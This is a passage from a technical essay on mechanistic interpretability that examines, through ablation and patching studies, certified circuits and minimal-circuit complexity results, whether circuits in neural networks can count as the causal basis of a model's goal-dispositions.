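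Even a strict version of the test holds the rest of the network at chosen values, so it shows only that the circuit suffices with those values. The test also covers only the prompts used, which is a particular problem for goal-dispositions because they apply to far more varied situations than a typical test set contains. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such interventions show how an edit changes the output under the tested conditions, but don't establish that the circuit is the only place where the behavior could be located.

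### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The 26 heads that complete the sentence about Mary are the classic example of a circuit tested in all these ways. Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small's logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one.

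They sorted the heads into seven classes, three of which perform the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this information on, which reduces later heads' attention to "John". Name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Of the other four classes, three play supporting roles and one pushes the output away from the right answer.

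Wang and colleagues traced these roles backwards from the output with a finer method called path patching. They replaced one head's activation with its value from another prompt, but let the change reach only a chosen target, such as the name movers. The other heads kept their original values. This separated the head's direct influence on the target from influence that passes through other heads.

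Ordinary patching revealed what the S-inhibition heads contribute. They carry two signals about the repeated name: which name it is, and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from altered sentences, in which one or both signals were wrong. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, random or reversed. With both signals reversed, the measured difference fell to −3.16, so the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". These few activations can therefore determine the answer, provided that the name movers and the rest of the network respond to them as usual.

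For the tests of the whole circuit, the researchers used mean ablation, with averages from sentences that contain three different names. Such sentences have the same grammar but no repeated name, so the averages preserve the grammar and remove the information that identifies the right answer. The researchers then applied three criteria:

- **Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full performance. Miller and colleagues later showed that this figure changes with details of the ablation.
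- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the researcher removes the same heads from both. They did stay similar when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, so something outside the circuit affects the task once those heads are gone.
- **Minimality** requires every head to make a difference, if necessary after the removal of some others. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

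Completeness is needed because a circuit can be faithful while omitting parts that the model uses. A version with only 13 of the heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit, but its incompleteness was much easier to show. Backup components can also hide a part's importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

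The completeness criterion resembles Lewis's demand for a complete cause, but Wang and colleagues apply it only to attention heads. Despite its name, the minimality criterion doesn't rule out a smaller circuit that would also be sufficient.

Wang and colleagues also tested their account on the intact model. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. This supports their account of the algorithm, although they note that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

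### From activations to weights

All the patching and ablation experiments on this circuit changed activations. Joshi and colleagues define the activations of layer $l$ as

$$a^{(l)} = f_\theta^{(l)}\big(a^{(l-1)}\big), \quad a^{(0)} = x,$$

where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Only $\theta$ stays the same from prompt to prompt, so an activation is a stage in the manifestation, like a crack spreading through a glass after a blow, and the standing basis has to lie in $\theta$.

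Activation patching doesn't change the network's weights, so it doesn't change its standing dispositions either. Before a circuit can be a candidate for the causal basis of a disposition, someone has to specify which weights produce the circuit's activations.

Each attention head has four weight matrices, which Wang and colleagues combine into two products. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes to the residual stream. To test whether the name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP and multiplied it by $W_{OV}$ and then by the model's output matrix. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The tendency to copy names is thus present in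 the weights, whether or not the model is processing a sentence that contains names.

Other features of a circuit have no direct counterpart in the weights. A head uses the same weights at every position in the text, so the circuit's share of all heads, 18%, describes its fixed parts better than the 1.1% figure, which counts each head separately at each position. In an ordinary transformer, a head also reads the sum of everything that earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so no single weight is specific to the connection between two heads. A researcher can block that connection during a run, but usually can't block it alone by deleting a weight.

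Gao and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, with only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They define a connection as a single nonzero weight, so their circuits are already sets of weights. One circuit, which determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. However, these models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so the weights listed for one circuit may not belong to it alone.

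The translation also has to include the parts that the experiments kept running but didn't count as part of the circuit. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these were the embeddings, which turn words and positions into numbers, the layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, the MLPs, and the output matrix, which turns the final stream into logits. These parts hold about 96 million of GPT-2 small's roughly 124 million weights, or 77%, while the circuit's 26 heads hold about 5 million, or 4%. The tests ablated only the other 118 heads, which hold the remaining 19%, and the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them.

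The share of weights that contribute to the answer may be smaller than 81%. For example, the output matrix has a row for each of about 50,000 tokens, but the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" depends directly on only two of those rows. The experiment can't show which weights contribute in the parts that it never ablated.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with a fixed average, so the head still adds the same numbers to the residual stream on every run. A network could store those numbers as extra weights. A successful test therefore shows that a modified network, with constants in place of the complement, has the disposition. Wang and colleagues used different averages for each sentence template, so their test required more than one set of constants. The replacement values depended on the prompt's grammar, which the circuit therefore did not have to compute.

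Finally, patching a component's activation doesn't predict what would happen if someone removed the weights behind it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several components, called carriers, contribute to the output. Let $\alpha_i(x)$ be the activation of carrier $i$ on prompt $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be its effect on the output per unit of activation. Copying the activation from prompt $x_A$ into a run on prompt $x_B$ changes the output by

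$$\beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big),$$

while removing the carrier's weights takes away $\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B)$. If the activation is 5 on both prompts, patching has no effect, but removal costs the network $5\beta_i$. If it is 5 on $x_A$ and 0 on $x_B$, patching adds $5\beta_i$, but removal makes no difference on $x_B$. Neither quantity sets a limit on the other without further assumptions, so a claim that certain weights are necessary has to be tested by changing those weights.

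## Whether a circuit still suffices when the rest of the network changes

A circuit that passes an ablation test is sufficient to produce the behavior when the rest of the network is held at the values chosen for the test. What this shows about the causal basis depends on how much the rest of the network could change before the circuit stopped producing the behavior.

### Three strengths of sufficiency

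Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a notation that makes the complement's role explicit. Let $f_G(x)$ be the output of the whole network $G$ on an input $x$, and let

$$f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha)$$

be the output when the circuit $C$ processes $x$ while the complement, $\overline{C}$, has the activations $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is a list of numbers, one for each activation in the complement. Given $\alpha$, the circuit matches the network on $x$ if

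$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x) \rVert \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference the researcher will accept. The statement that a circuit is sufficient can then mean any of three things:

- **Fixed-value sufficiency:** the circuit matches the network for one chosen $\alpha$, such as all zeros or a set of averages.
- **Patching-robustness:** the circuit matches the network for every $\alpha$ that the complement can reach when the network processes inputs from a chosen range $Z$. Hadad and colleagues write this set of reachable activations as $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(Z)$.
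- **Unconditional sufficiency:** the circuit matches the network for any $\alpha$ whatever.

Hadad and colleagues study fixed values and patching-robustness. For the circuit to be the basis by itself, the philosophical definition of a basis requires unconditional sufficiency. Suppose a second network has the same circuit but different weights in the circuit's complement. If the circuit works whatever the complement's activations are, the second network behaves like the first on input $x$. But if the circuit fails when the complement has some particular activations $\alpha$, someone could usually build a complement that produces $\alpha$, for instance by adjusting the constants that its components add to their outputs. The resulting network would have the circuit without the behavior, so the circuit would not be sufficient.

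A patching-robust circuit can stop being sufficient when the complement's weights change, because those weights determine which activations the complement can reach. Suppose a circuit adds 4 to the logit of "Mary" relative to "John", and the complement adds $w \cdot s$, where $w$ is a weight and $s$ varies between −1 and 1 from prompt to prompt. If $w$ is 0.5, the complement's contribution never varies by more than 1, so the circuit is patching-robust with a tolerance of 1. If further training raises $w$ to 6 without changing any of the circuit's weights, the complement can subtract 6, and the network may answer "John".

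This circuit was never unconditionally sufficient, even when $w$ was 0.5, because a contribution of −100 would have outweighed it. The same is true of most circuits in a transformer, because every component adds to the residual stream and a large enough contribution from one omitted head can outweigh the circuit's. To be unconditionally sufficient, a circuit would have to include nearly every component with a route to the output, which is close to the whole network.

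A patching-robust circuit does point to a more modest basis, though, which is the property of having both the circuit and a complement whose activations stay within the tested range. This property is sufficient for the behavior on the inputs tested. It is less specific than the full weight set, because many different sets of complement weights would keep the activations in range, but it still depends partly on the complement.

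The three claims are not strictly ordered by strength. Setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that no input can produce. Setting them to their averages may do the same, because there may be no single input that produces average activations everywhere. A circuit that is robust to patching can therefore fail when the rest of the network's activations are set to zero.

### Why a constant is a contribution

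A circuit's components take inputs from outside the circuit, and choosing a circuit does not determine what those inputs should be, as Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. This weakens one possible defense of fixed-value tests, that constants contribute nothing and so a circuit that succeeds alongside them has succeeded alone.

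Suppose a component switches on only if its inputs add up to at least 5. On the relevant prompts, the circuit supplies 3 and the complement always supplies 2. Replacing the complement's output with its average keeps the total at 5, so the circuit passes the test. Setting that output to zero lowers the total to 3, and the circuit fails although it does the same thing in both tests. In the intact network, the complement's weights produce the other 2, so they are part of the cause even though their contribution never varies.

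Setting the complement to zero can also change whether the component turns on. If the circuit supplies 6 and the complement normally supplies −4, the component stays off in the intact network. Zeroing the complement turns the component on, so anyone relying on the test would credit the circuit with a behavior that the network doesn't have.

Miller and colleagues measured how much these choices change the indirect-object circuit's score of 87%. The score fell when they replaced the averages with activations from individual prompts, and fell again when they ablated at every position in the text. It rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and when they used more sentences to compute the averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, or below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong name.

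The circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. It scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first, and the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit scored well below the model on some prompts and above it on others. A good average can therefore come partly from errors that cancel out, but a disposition to give the right answer has to hold in individual cases.

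### Testing against many states of the complement

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, so the correct circuits were known in advance. The other four came from trained models: the indirect-object circuit, one that continues a repeated sequence, one that completes Python documentation, and one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

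The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random prompt. The rest of the network took its activations from an altered prompt, such as one with the year 1901 in place of 1973. Both compiled circuits passed and all four trained ones failed. The test is strict, since a circuit that did slightly better than the model on most prompts would also fail. Failure therefore shows that the rest of the network makes a consistent difference, but not that the circuit gives wrong answers.

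Shi and colleagues also ran what they call a sufficiency test, which a circuit passes if it is more faithful to the model than random circuits of a given size. The indirect-object and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. This is good evidence that these circuits are not arbitrary parts of the model. But the test doesn't measure how much they rely on the complement, because a circuit could be more faithful than every random circuit and still depend on it.

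In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) came closer to testing patching-robustness. They took three of these circuits and paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts, which supplied the complement's activations. Each circuit was thus tested against 1,000 reachable states of the complement on every prompt. Earlier tests had used more closely matched pairs, in which the altered sentence about Mary kept the same place and object and changed only the names.

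They measured how far the circuit's next-token probabilities were from the full model's, with 0 meaning identical.

| Circuit | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The documentation circuit is the clearest example of how the rest of the network can interfere. Its task is to predict the next parameter of a function. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same altered prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". In those cases the circuit tended to predict "file", although the word didn't appear in the prompt it was completing. The word must have reached the output through components outside the circuit.

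The indirect-object circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some normally dormant components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. If so, a researcher who tested the circuit only on sentences about drinks and groceries could conclude that those components don't matter.

The year circuit did better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases were the worst because the original prompt contained a late year such as 94, which leaves few correct answers, while the altered prompt contained 01, which makes almost any answer correct.

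These differences cover the model's whole vocabulary, so a large one doesn't always mean that the circuit produced the wrong name. The circuit's discoverers set out to explain the choice between two names, not the probability of every other word. A million pairs is also only a sample, so it can reveal states of the complement that break a circuit but can't prove that there are no others.

### Certified circuits

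Hadad and colleagues obtained such proofs for small image networks. They used a verifier, a program that bounds a network's output across a continuous range of inputs. To check patching-robustness, they joined two copies of a network. One copy processes a slightly altered image $z$ and supplies the complement's activations. The other runs the circuit on the original image $x$, using those activations in place of its own complement's. If the verifier proves that the output stays within $\delta$ of the full network's for every $z$ in the range, the proof covers infinitely many states of the complement.

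They found the circuits by starting with the whole network and working backwards from the output, dropping each component if the circuit still met their standard without it. One version set the complement to zero, another set it to averages from training images, and a third dropped a component only if the verifier could certify the result. They then ran the verifier on all the circuits.

One network classified photographs (CIFAR-10), one handwritten digits (MNIST) and one traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth estimated a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). Each circuit had to account for the network's output on only three images, and the researchers ran the search on at least 100 such sets of images per network. The table gives the share of circuits that passed, with their average size in brackets.

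| Network | Components | Found with zeros | Found with averages | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 46.4% (65.1) | 33.3% (64.1) | 100% (65.6) |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 58.0% (20.0) | 55.7% (19.2) | 100% (17.0) |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 38.0% (32.6) | 40.5% (33.4) | 100% (34.3) |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 57.1% (5.8) | 63.3% (5.4) | 100% (5.4) |

(Hadad and colleagues give the number of MNIST neurons as 31, but the layer sizes they list add up to 34.)

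The certified circuits passed every time because the search kept only circuits the verifier had approved, so only the other two columns and the sizes are informative. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with fixed values were patching-robust, so fixed-value sufficiency does not reliably predict even this limited kind of robustness. The certified circuits were about the same size, which suggests that the ordinary searches often kept the wrong components rather than too few.

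None of these circuits is small relative to its network. The certified ones contain, on average, between half and nine tenths of the components considered, even though they only have to account for three images. The figure for CIFAR-10 is especially high partly because the researchers allowed the correct answer's logit to differ by only 0.1. In the three networks with filters, the search also left in place the final, densely connected layers, which hold most of the weights.

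The percentages leave out cases in which the verifier timed out. For CIFAR-10 these were 31% of all cases, so the true pass rate for circuits found with zeros could be anywhere from 32% to 63%.

### Widening the range

The range of images $z$ was narrow. For the digits, no pixel could differ from the original by more than 0.01 in the network's input units, so the complement was responding to almost the same image as the circuit and could contribute nearly everything it normally does. If $z$ had to equal $x$, even an empty circuit would pass, because the complement would supply the network's usual activations. This explains how a certified circuit can be smaller than one found by setting the complement's activations to zero.

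When Hadad and colleagues widened the range, fewer of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed, and the certified circuits grew. On the digits, with a limit of 0.005 per pixel, 87% of the circuits found with zeros and 93% of those found with averages passed. At 0.05, about 1% of each did, and the average certified circuit had grown from 11.3 neurons to 23.2. On the runway images, the pass rates fell from 93% and 100% to zero, and the certified circuits grew from 4.6 filters to 7.1 out of 8.

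The more the rest of the network can vary, the larger the circuit has to be to remain sufficient. Unconditional sufficiency is the extreme case, where the rest of the network may do anything. The experiments don't test this case, but in the runway network a change of 0.05 per pixel was already enough to require most of the filters.

A disposition also has to hold across a range of stimuli, so Hadad and colleagues tested the circuits on altered inputs. They call a circuit input-robust if it matches the network on every input in a continuous range while the rest of the network is held at fixed values, here zeros. They compared circuits they had checked only on the original images with circuits the verifier had certified across the range.

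| Network | Checked on the original images | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% (16.5) | 100% (19.2) |
| MNIST | 19.2% (12.6) | 100% (15.8) |
| GTSRB | 27.6% (28.9) | 100% (29.6) |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% (5.8) | 100% (6.8) |

Certification added only one to three components on average, but without them most circuits failed on altered images that look the same as the originals to a person. For one photograph of a bird, the certified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the ordinary search had dropped. It was the only filter in that layer that responded strongly and positively to the part of the picture that contained most of the alteration.

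These failure rates depend on how closely the outputs have to agree. When the researchers found and tested digit circuits by a looser standard, under which the right answer had to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the ordinary circuits passed instead of 19%. The looser standard is arguably closer to what a disposition requires, since a disposition manifests in the answer rather than its exact score.

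A circuit could be robust to new inputs but not to patching in the rest of the network, or the reverse. A causal basis for a goal-disposition needs both kinds of robustness, since new inputs simultaneously change what the circuit receives and what the rest of the network does. Hadad and colleagues certified both together only for single images of digits.

It is unclear how far the results carry over to language models. Certifying one circuit in the 72-filter network took about 90 minutes on average, while an ordinary search took a fraction of a second, and verification remains difficult for transformers. The pass rates may well differ in larger networks. But in a network of any size, which activations are reachable depends on the weights outside the circuit, because this follows from how a network computes.

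### Silencing everything else

For language models and similar networks, the nearest available test is still to ablate everything outside the circuit at once. *Retrieval and competition* reports a detailed example from May 2026 using ESM2-8M, a transformer with 8 million weights that predicts hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine, and when the researchers hid the first position, the model usually predicted methionine, even for proteins that begin with something else.

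The researchers first zeroed components only at the hidden position. Two attention heads then seemed to be enough. Together they gave methionine in all of the test sequences, while one alone gave it in 50% and the other in 5%. However, one of these heads reads from a marker at the start of the sequence, and the full model was still processing that marker. When the researchers zeroed components at every position, the two heads no longer sufficed. The smallest working set usually consisted of the attention heads in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4. The first test had missed the MLPs' contribution because it left them running at the other positions.

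Even this larger circuit didn't reproduce the model's behavior. At the first position, it predicted methionine more strongly than the full model did. But when the researchers hid a position inside the protein, the isolated circuit predicted methionine 41% of the time, while the full model never did. The circuit therefore suffices for predicting methionine at the start, but not for limiting that prediction to the start. Inside the protein, competing predictions from the rest of the network normally outweigh the circuit's signal, and zeroing the rest of the network removed them.

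The complement can also outweigh the circuit at the first position when only the input changes. The researchers placed a growing chain of the amino acid alanine after the hidden position. The logit for methionine stayed roughly constant while the logit for alanine rose, and after nine or ten alanines the model predicted alanine instead. The circuit is therefore not patching-robust over any range that includes such sequences.

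A goal could have the same structure. One circuit might push toward an outcome in every situation, while other parts of the network outweigh it in all but a few. A researcher who isolated the circuit would see it push toward the outcome in more situations than the whole network does, and might conclude that the circuit causes a disposition that the network doesn't have.

The weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI give circuits a better chance of working on their own, because each component has so few connections. The circuits they found for 20 simple Python coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. For the rest of the network, they used averages from the general training data instead of the task prompts. Unlike the averages for the indirect-object circuit, these can't contain information about the particular kind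 of prompt. This test is more demanding, but it still shows only that the circuit suffices when the rest of the network is held at fixed values.

Gao and colleagues have better evidence from a test in which the rest of the network was running. One circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, and a later attention head triggers the second bracket if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The intact model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model add one bracket too many, as the account also implies. The circuit thus predicted the network's errors even though the rest of the network was free to respond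 to each prompt.

Even in these models, the circuits remain connected to the rest of the network. The two neurons and two attention channels at the center of the circuit for closing quotation marks have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Any incoming connection could carry a signal that disrupts the circuit on some other text. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing the rest of the network at its average activations is an imperfect test. They think full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that this should make no difference.

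*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of model, describes a method that removes one weight, records the effect across a large body of text, and scores an explanation of when that weight matters. The text covers far more situations than a set of task prompts. But the rest of the network stays in place, so the explanation describes what the weight does in that network, not what it would do in a different one.

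### The complement as background

A defender of the circuit can still treat the complement as part of Mackie's causal field, the background that a causal claim takes for granted. The claim is still useful, because within a particular network, with the complement in a stated range, a circuit can explain why the network gives one answer and not another. Patching-robustness makes the background precise, since $\mathcal{H}_{\overline{C}}(Z)$ is exactly the set of complement states the claim covers. An engineer could even use the claim after further training, without finding the circuit again. If the circuit's weights haven't changed, and the complement's activations on a tested input are still in the old set, the network's output on that input is still within $\delta$ of what it was.

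Holding the rest of the network constant doesn't make the circuit sufficient by itself, since Lewis's complete cause still has to include whatever the rest contributes. In Mackie's house fire, the inflammable material is there whatever starts the fire, but the rest of the network receives the same input as the circuit and responds to it, as the romantic objects and the chain of alanines show. Holding it constant removes that response, which may be part of what makes the network's behavior appropriate to the situation.

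This matters more for goals than for sentence completions, because a goal affects behavior in more varied situations, and these will put the rest of the network into a much wider range of states. If the small image networks are any guide, a circuit that works in all of those states will have to be considerably larger than one that works on a single kind of prompt.

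## Whether there is one smallest sufficient circuit

Even a circuit large enough to work in every situation could contain idle components. The 1982 definition requires a basis to be causally operative, so a defender of the circuit could remove these and call the remainder the minimal basis, meaning that it would no longer suffice if it lost any part. But one network can contain several such circuits, and they may have no components in common.

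### Five minimal circuits in one small network

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six components. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each 0 or 1. The network combines its components with XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1 and 0 otherwise. The components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

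and the output is the XOR of all six.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Equal values cancel under XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. That leaves $v_1$, and the output always equals $x_2$.

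A circuit is sufficient if the output still equals $x_2$ for all four inputs when every component outside the circuit is set to 0. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ is sufficient. So is $\{v_2, v_4\}$, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, although neither $v_2$ nor $v_4$ is sufficient alone. These two circuits share no component, and both are minimal, meaning that no component can be removed without losing sufficiency. Since $v_3$ is a copy of $v_2$ and $v_5$ is a copy of $v_4$, three more pairs are also minimal circuits. This network of six components therefore has five minimal circuits.

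"Minimal" can also mean something weaker or stronger than this. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced the weakest standard, quasi-minimality, because it is much easier to meet than the others. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four:

| Standard | What must be true of the sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
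| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or set of components breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit in the network has fewer components | $\{v_1\}$ |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because it fails without $v_1$, but it isn't locally minimal because it works without $v_6$. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if it loses any one component, yet it works if it loses $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. (Hadad and colleagues say that $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$ meets only the weakest standard. In fact it is locally minimal too, since removing any one of the five changes the output for some input.)

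A minimal basis in the philosophical sense is a subset-minimal circuit, and this network has five. Choosing the one with the fewest components would single out $\{v_1\}$, but the 1982 definition doesn't rank bases by size, and the number of components in a circuit depends on what we treat as one component. Choosing by size can also produce a tie. If a network had three components that all equaled $x_2$, its output would be $x_2 \oplus x_2 \oplus x_2 = x_2$, and each of the three would be a smallest sufficient circuit.

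### Why adding a component can break a circuit

A sufficient condition remains sufficient when we add to it, as in the glass example, where "blue, and with this microstructure" was still sufficient. This doesn't seem to hold for circuits. $\{v_1\}$ passes the test, but adding $v_2$ gives $\{v_1, v_2\}$, which outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and is wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1.

Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if a circuit that passes always continues to pass as it grows. If $\Phi(C, G)$ means that circuit $C$ passes the test in network $G$, then for all circuits $C \subseteq C'$,

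$$\Phi(C, G) \implies \Phi(C', G).$$

The test of $\{v_1\}$ showed that the output is right when $v_1$ is working and the other five components are 0. The test of $\{v_1, v_2\}$ changes that condition by letting $v_2$ work, so the two results don't conflict. $v_1$ was sufficient only with $v_2$ set to 0. In the intact network $v_2$ is working, and the output is right only because $v_3$ cancels it. Any full statement of the basis has to include this cancellation, even though it occurs in the complement of $\{v_1\}$.

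Similarly, the 13-head version of the circuit for the sentence about Mary matched GPT-2 small more closely than the full 26-head version did.

A stricter test doesn't necessarily reduce the number of minimal circuits. Suppose we require patching-robustness, meaning that the circuit must still work when it processes one input and the complement takes its values from any other. $\{v_1\}$ still passes, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ respond to the same input and cancel, as do $v_4$ and $v_5$. $\{v_2, v_4\}$ also passes, because the remaining components, $v_1$, $v_3$ and $v_5$, always cancel. But $\{v_1, v_2\}$ fails again, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ now respond to different inputs.

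The rival circuits disappear only if the omitted components can vary independently. If each can take any value it ever produces, in any combination with the others, then changing any one of $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$ or $v_5$ when it is omitted flips the output, so the only minimal circuit is $\{v_1, \dots, v_5\}$. If $v_6$ could also be 1, which it never is, only the whole network would suffice. In this example, a sufficiency requirement strict enough to pick out a single circuit also makes that circuit nearly as large as the network.

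Hadad and colleagues proved that a test is monotonic under conditions much like these. Their test requires a circuit to match the network on every input in a range $Z$, whatever activations the complement takes from inputs in a range $Z'$. It is monotonic if $Z'$ includes all of $Z$ and the reachable activations are "closed under concatenation". This means that if one input produces certain activations in some components, and another input produces certain activations in other components, a single input in $Z'$ produces both.

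The idea behind the proof is that a component added to the circuit starts responding to the circuit's own input. Under these conditions, the smaller circuit already had to work with any value the component now produces, so adding the component creates no new case in which the circuit could fail.

The XOR network doesn't satisfy closure, since no input makes $v_2$ equal 0 and $v_3$ equal 1. Ordinary layered networks don't satisfy it either, unless their later activations never change. The activations in one layer determine those in the next, so the two layers can't take their values in every combination. A particular test may still be monotonic in such a network, but this proof doesn't guarantee it.

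### What a search can find

Many automated methods look for a circuit by greedy search, which tries removing the network's components one at a time and drops each one whose removal leaves a circuit that still passes the test. Hadad and colleagues proved that if the test is monotonic, one pass of this search ends at a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller sufficient one. Then it would have some component that the smaller circuit lacks. When the search tried removing that component, the remaining circuit would still have contained the smaller one, so by monotonicity it would have passed the test and the component would have been dropped.

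The guarantee doesn't make the result unique, because a different order of removal can lead to a different subset-minimal circuit. The result may also not be the smallest one.

Without monotonicity, the search can stop much too early. In the XOR network, it removes only $v_6$, whatever order it follows, although one component would be enough. Hadad and colleagues give another example, a network that outputs $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ both equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $v_3$ equals $x$. (ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.) For inputs between 0 and 1, the network outputs $x$, and $v_3$ alone would do the same. But removing any one of the three changes the output, so the search keeps them all. With a thousand more canceling pairs, the search would keep all 2,003 components, although $v_3$ alone would still be enough.

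Repeated passes guarantee a locally minimal circuit but may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the network's size. A binary search needs far fewer tests, roughly the logarithm of the size, but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard such problems are in the worst case. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, treated each neuron as a component, and set everything outside the circuit to zero.

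| Problem | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit below a given size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means comparing it with the network on every possible input. Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation to the smallest circuit. They leave open how hard the problem is for subset-minimality without a limit on size, which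 is the standard that corresponds to a minimal basis.

Circuits could be easier to find in trained networks than in the worst case, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their results also help explain the circuits that published methods find. Removing components one at a time takes polynomial time and is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can include many unnecessary components.

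Having several sufficient circuits can also make a disposition harder to remove permanently. Deleting $v_1$ from the XOR network makes the output 0 for every input, so the disposition seems gone. But later deleting $v_3$ and $v_5$ as well restores it through $v_2$ and $v_4$. Further training could restore a goal in the same way, by silencing components that had been canceling another circuit for it.

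To prevent this in the XOR network, someone would have to delete at least one component of every sufficient circuit, for example by deleting $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$. Adolfi and colleagues call a set like this a necessary circuit, and finding a small one is NP-hard even for a single input.

### Rival circuits in trained networks

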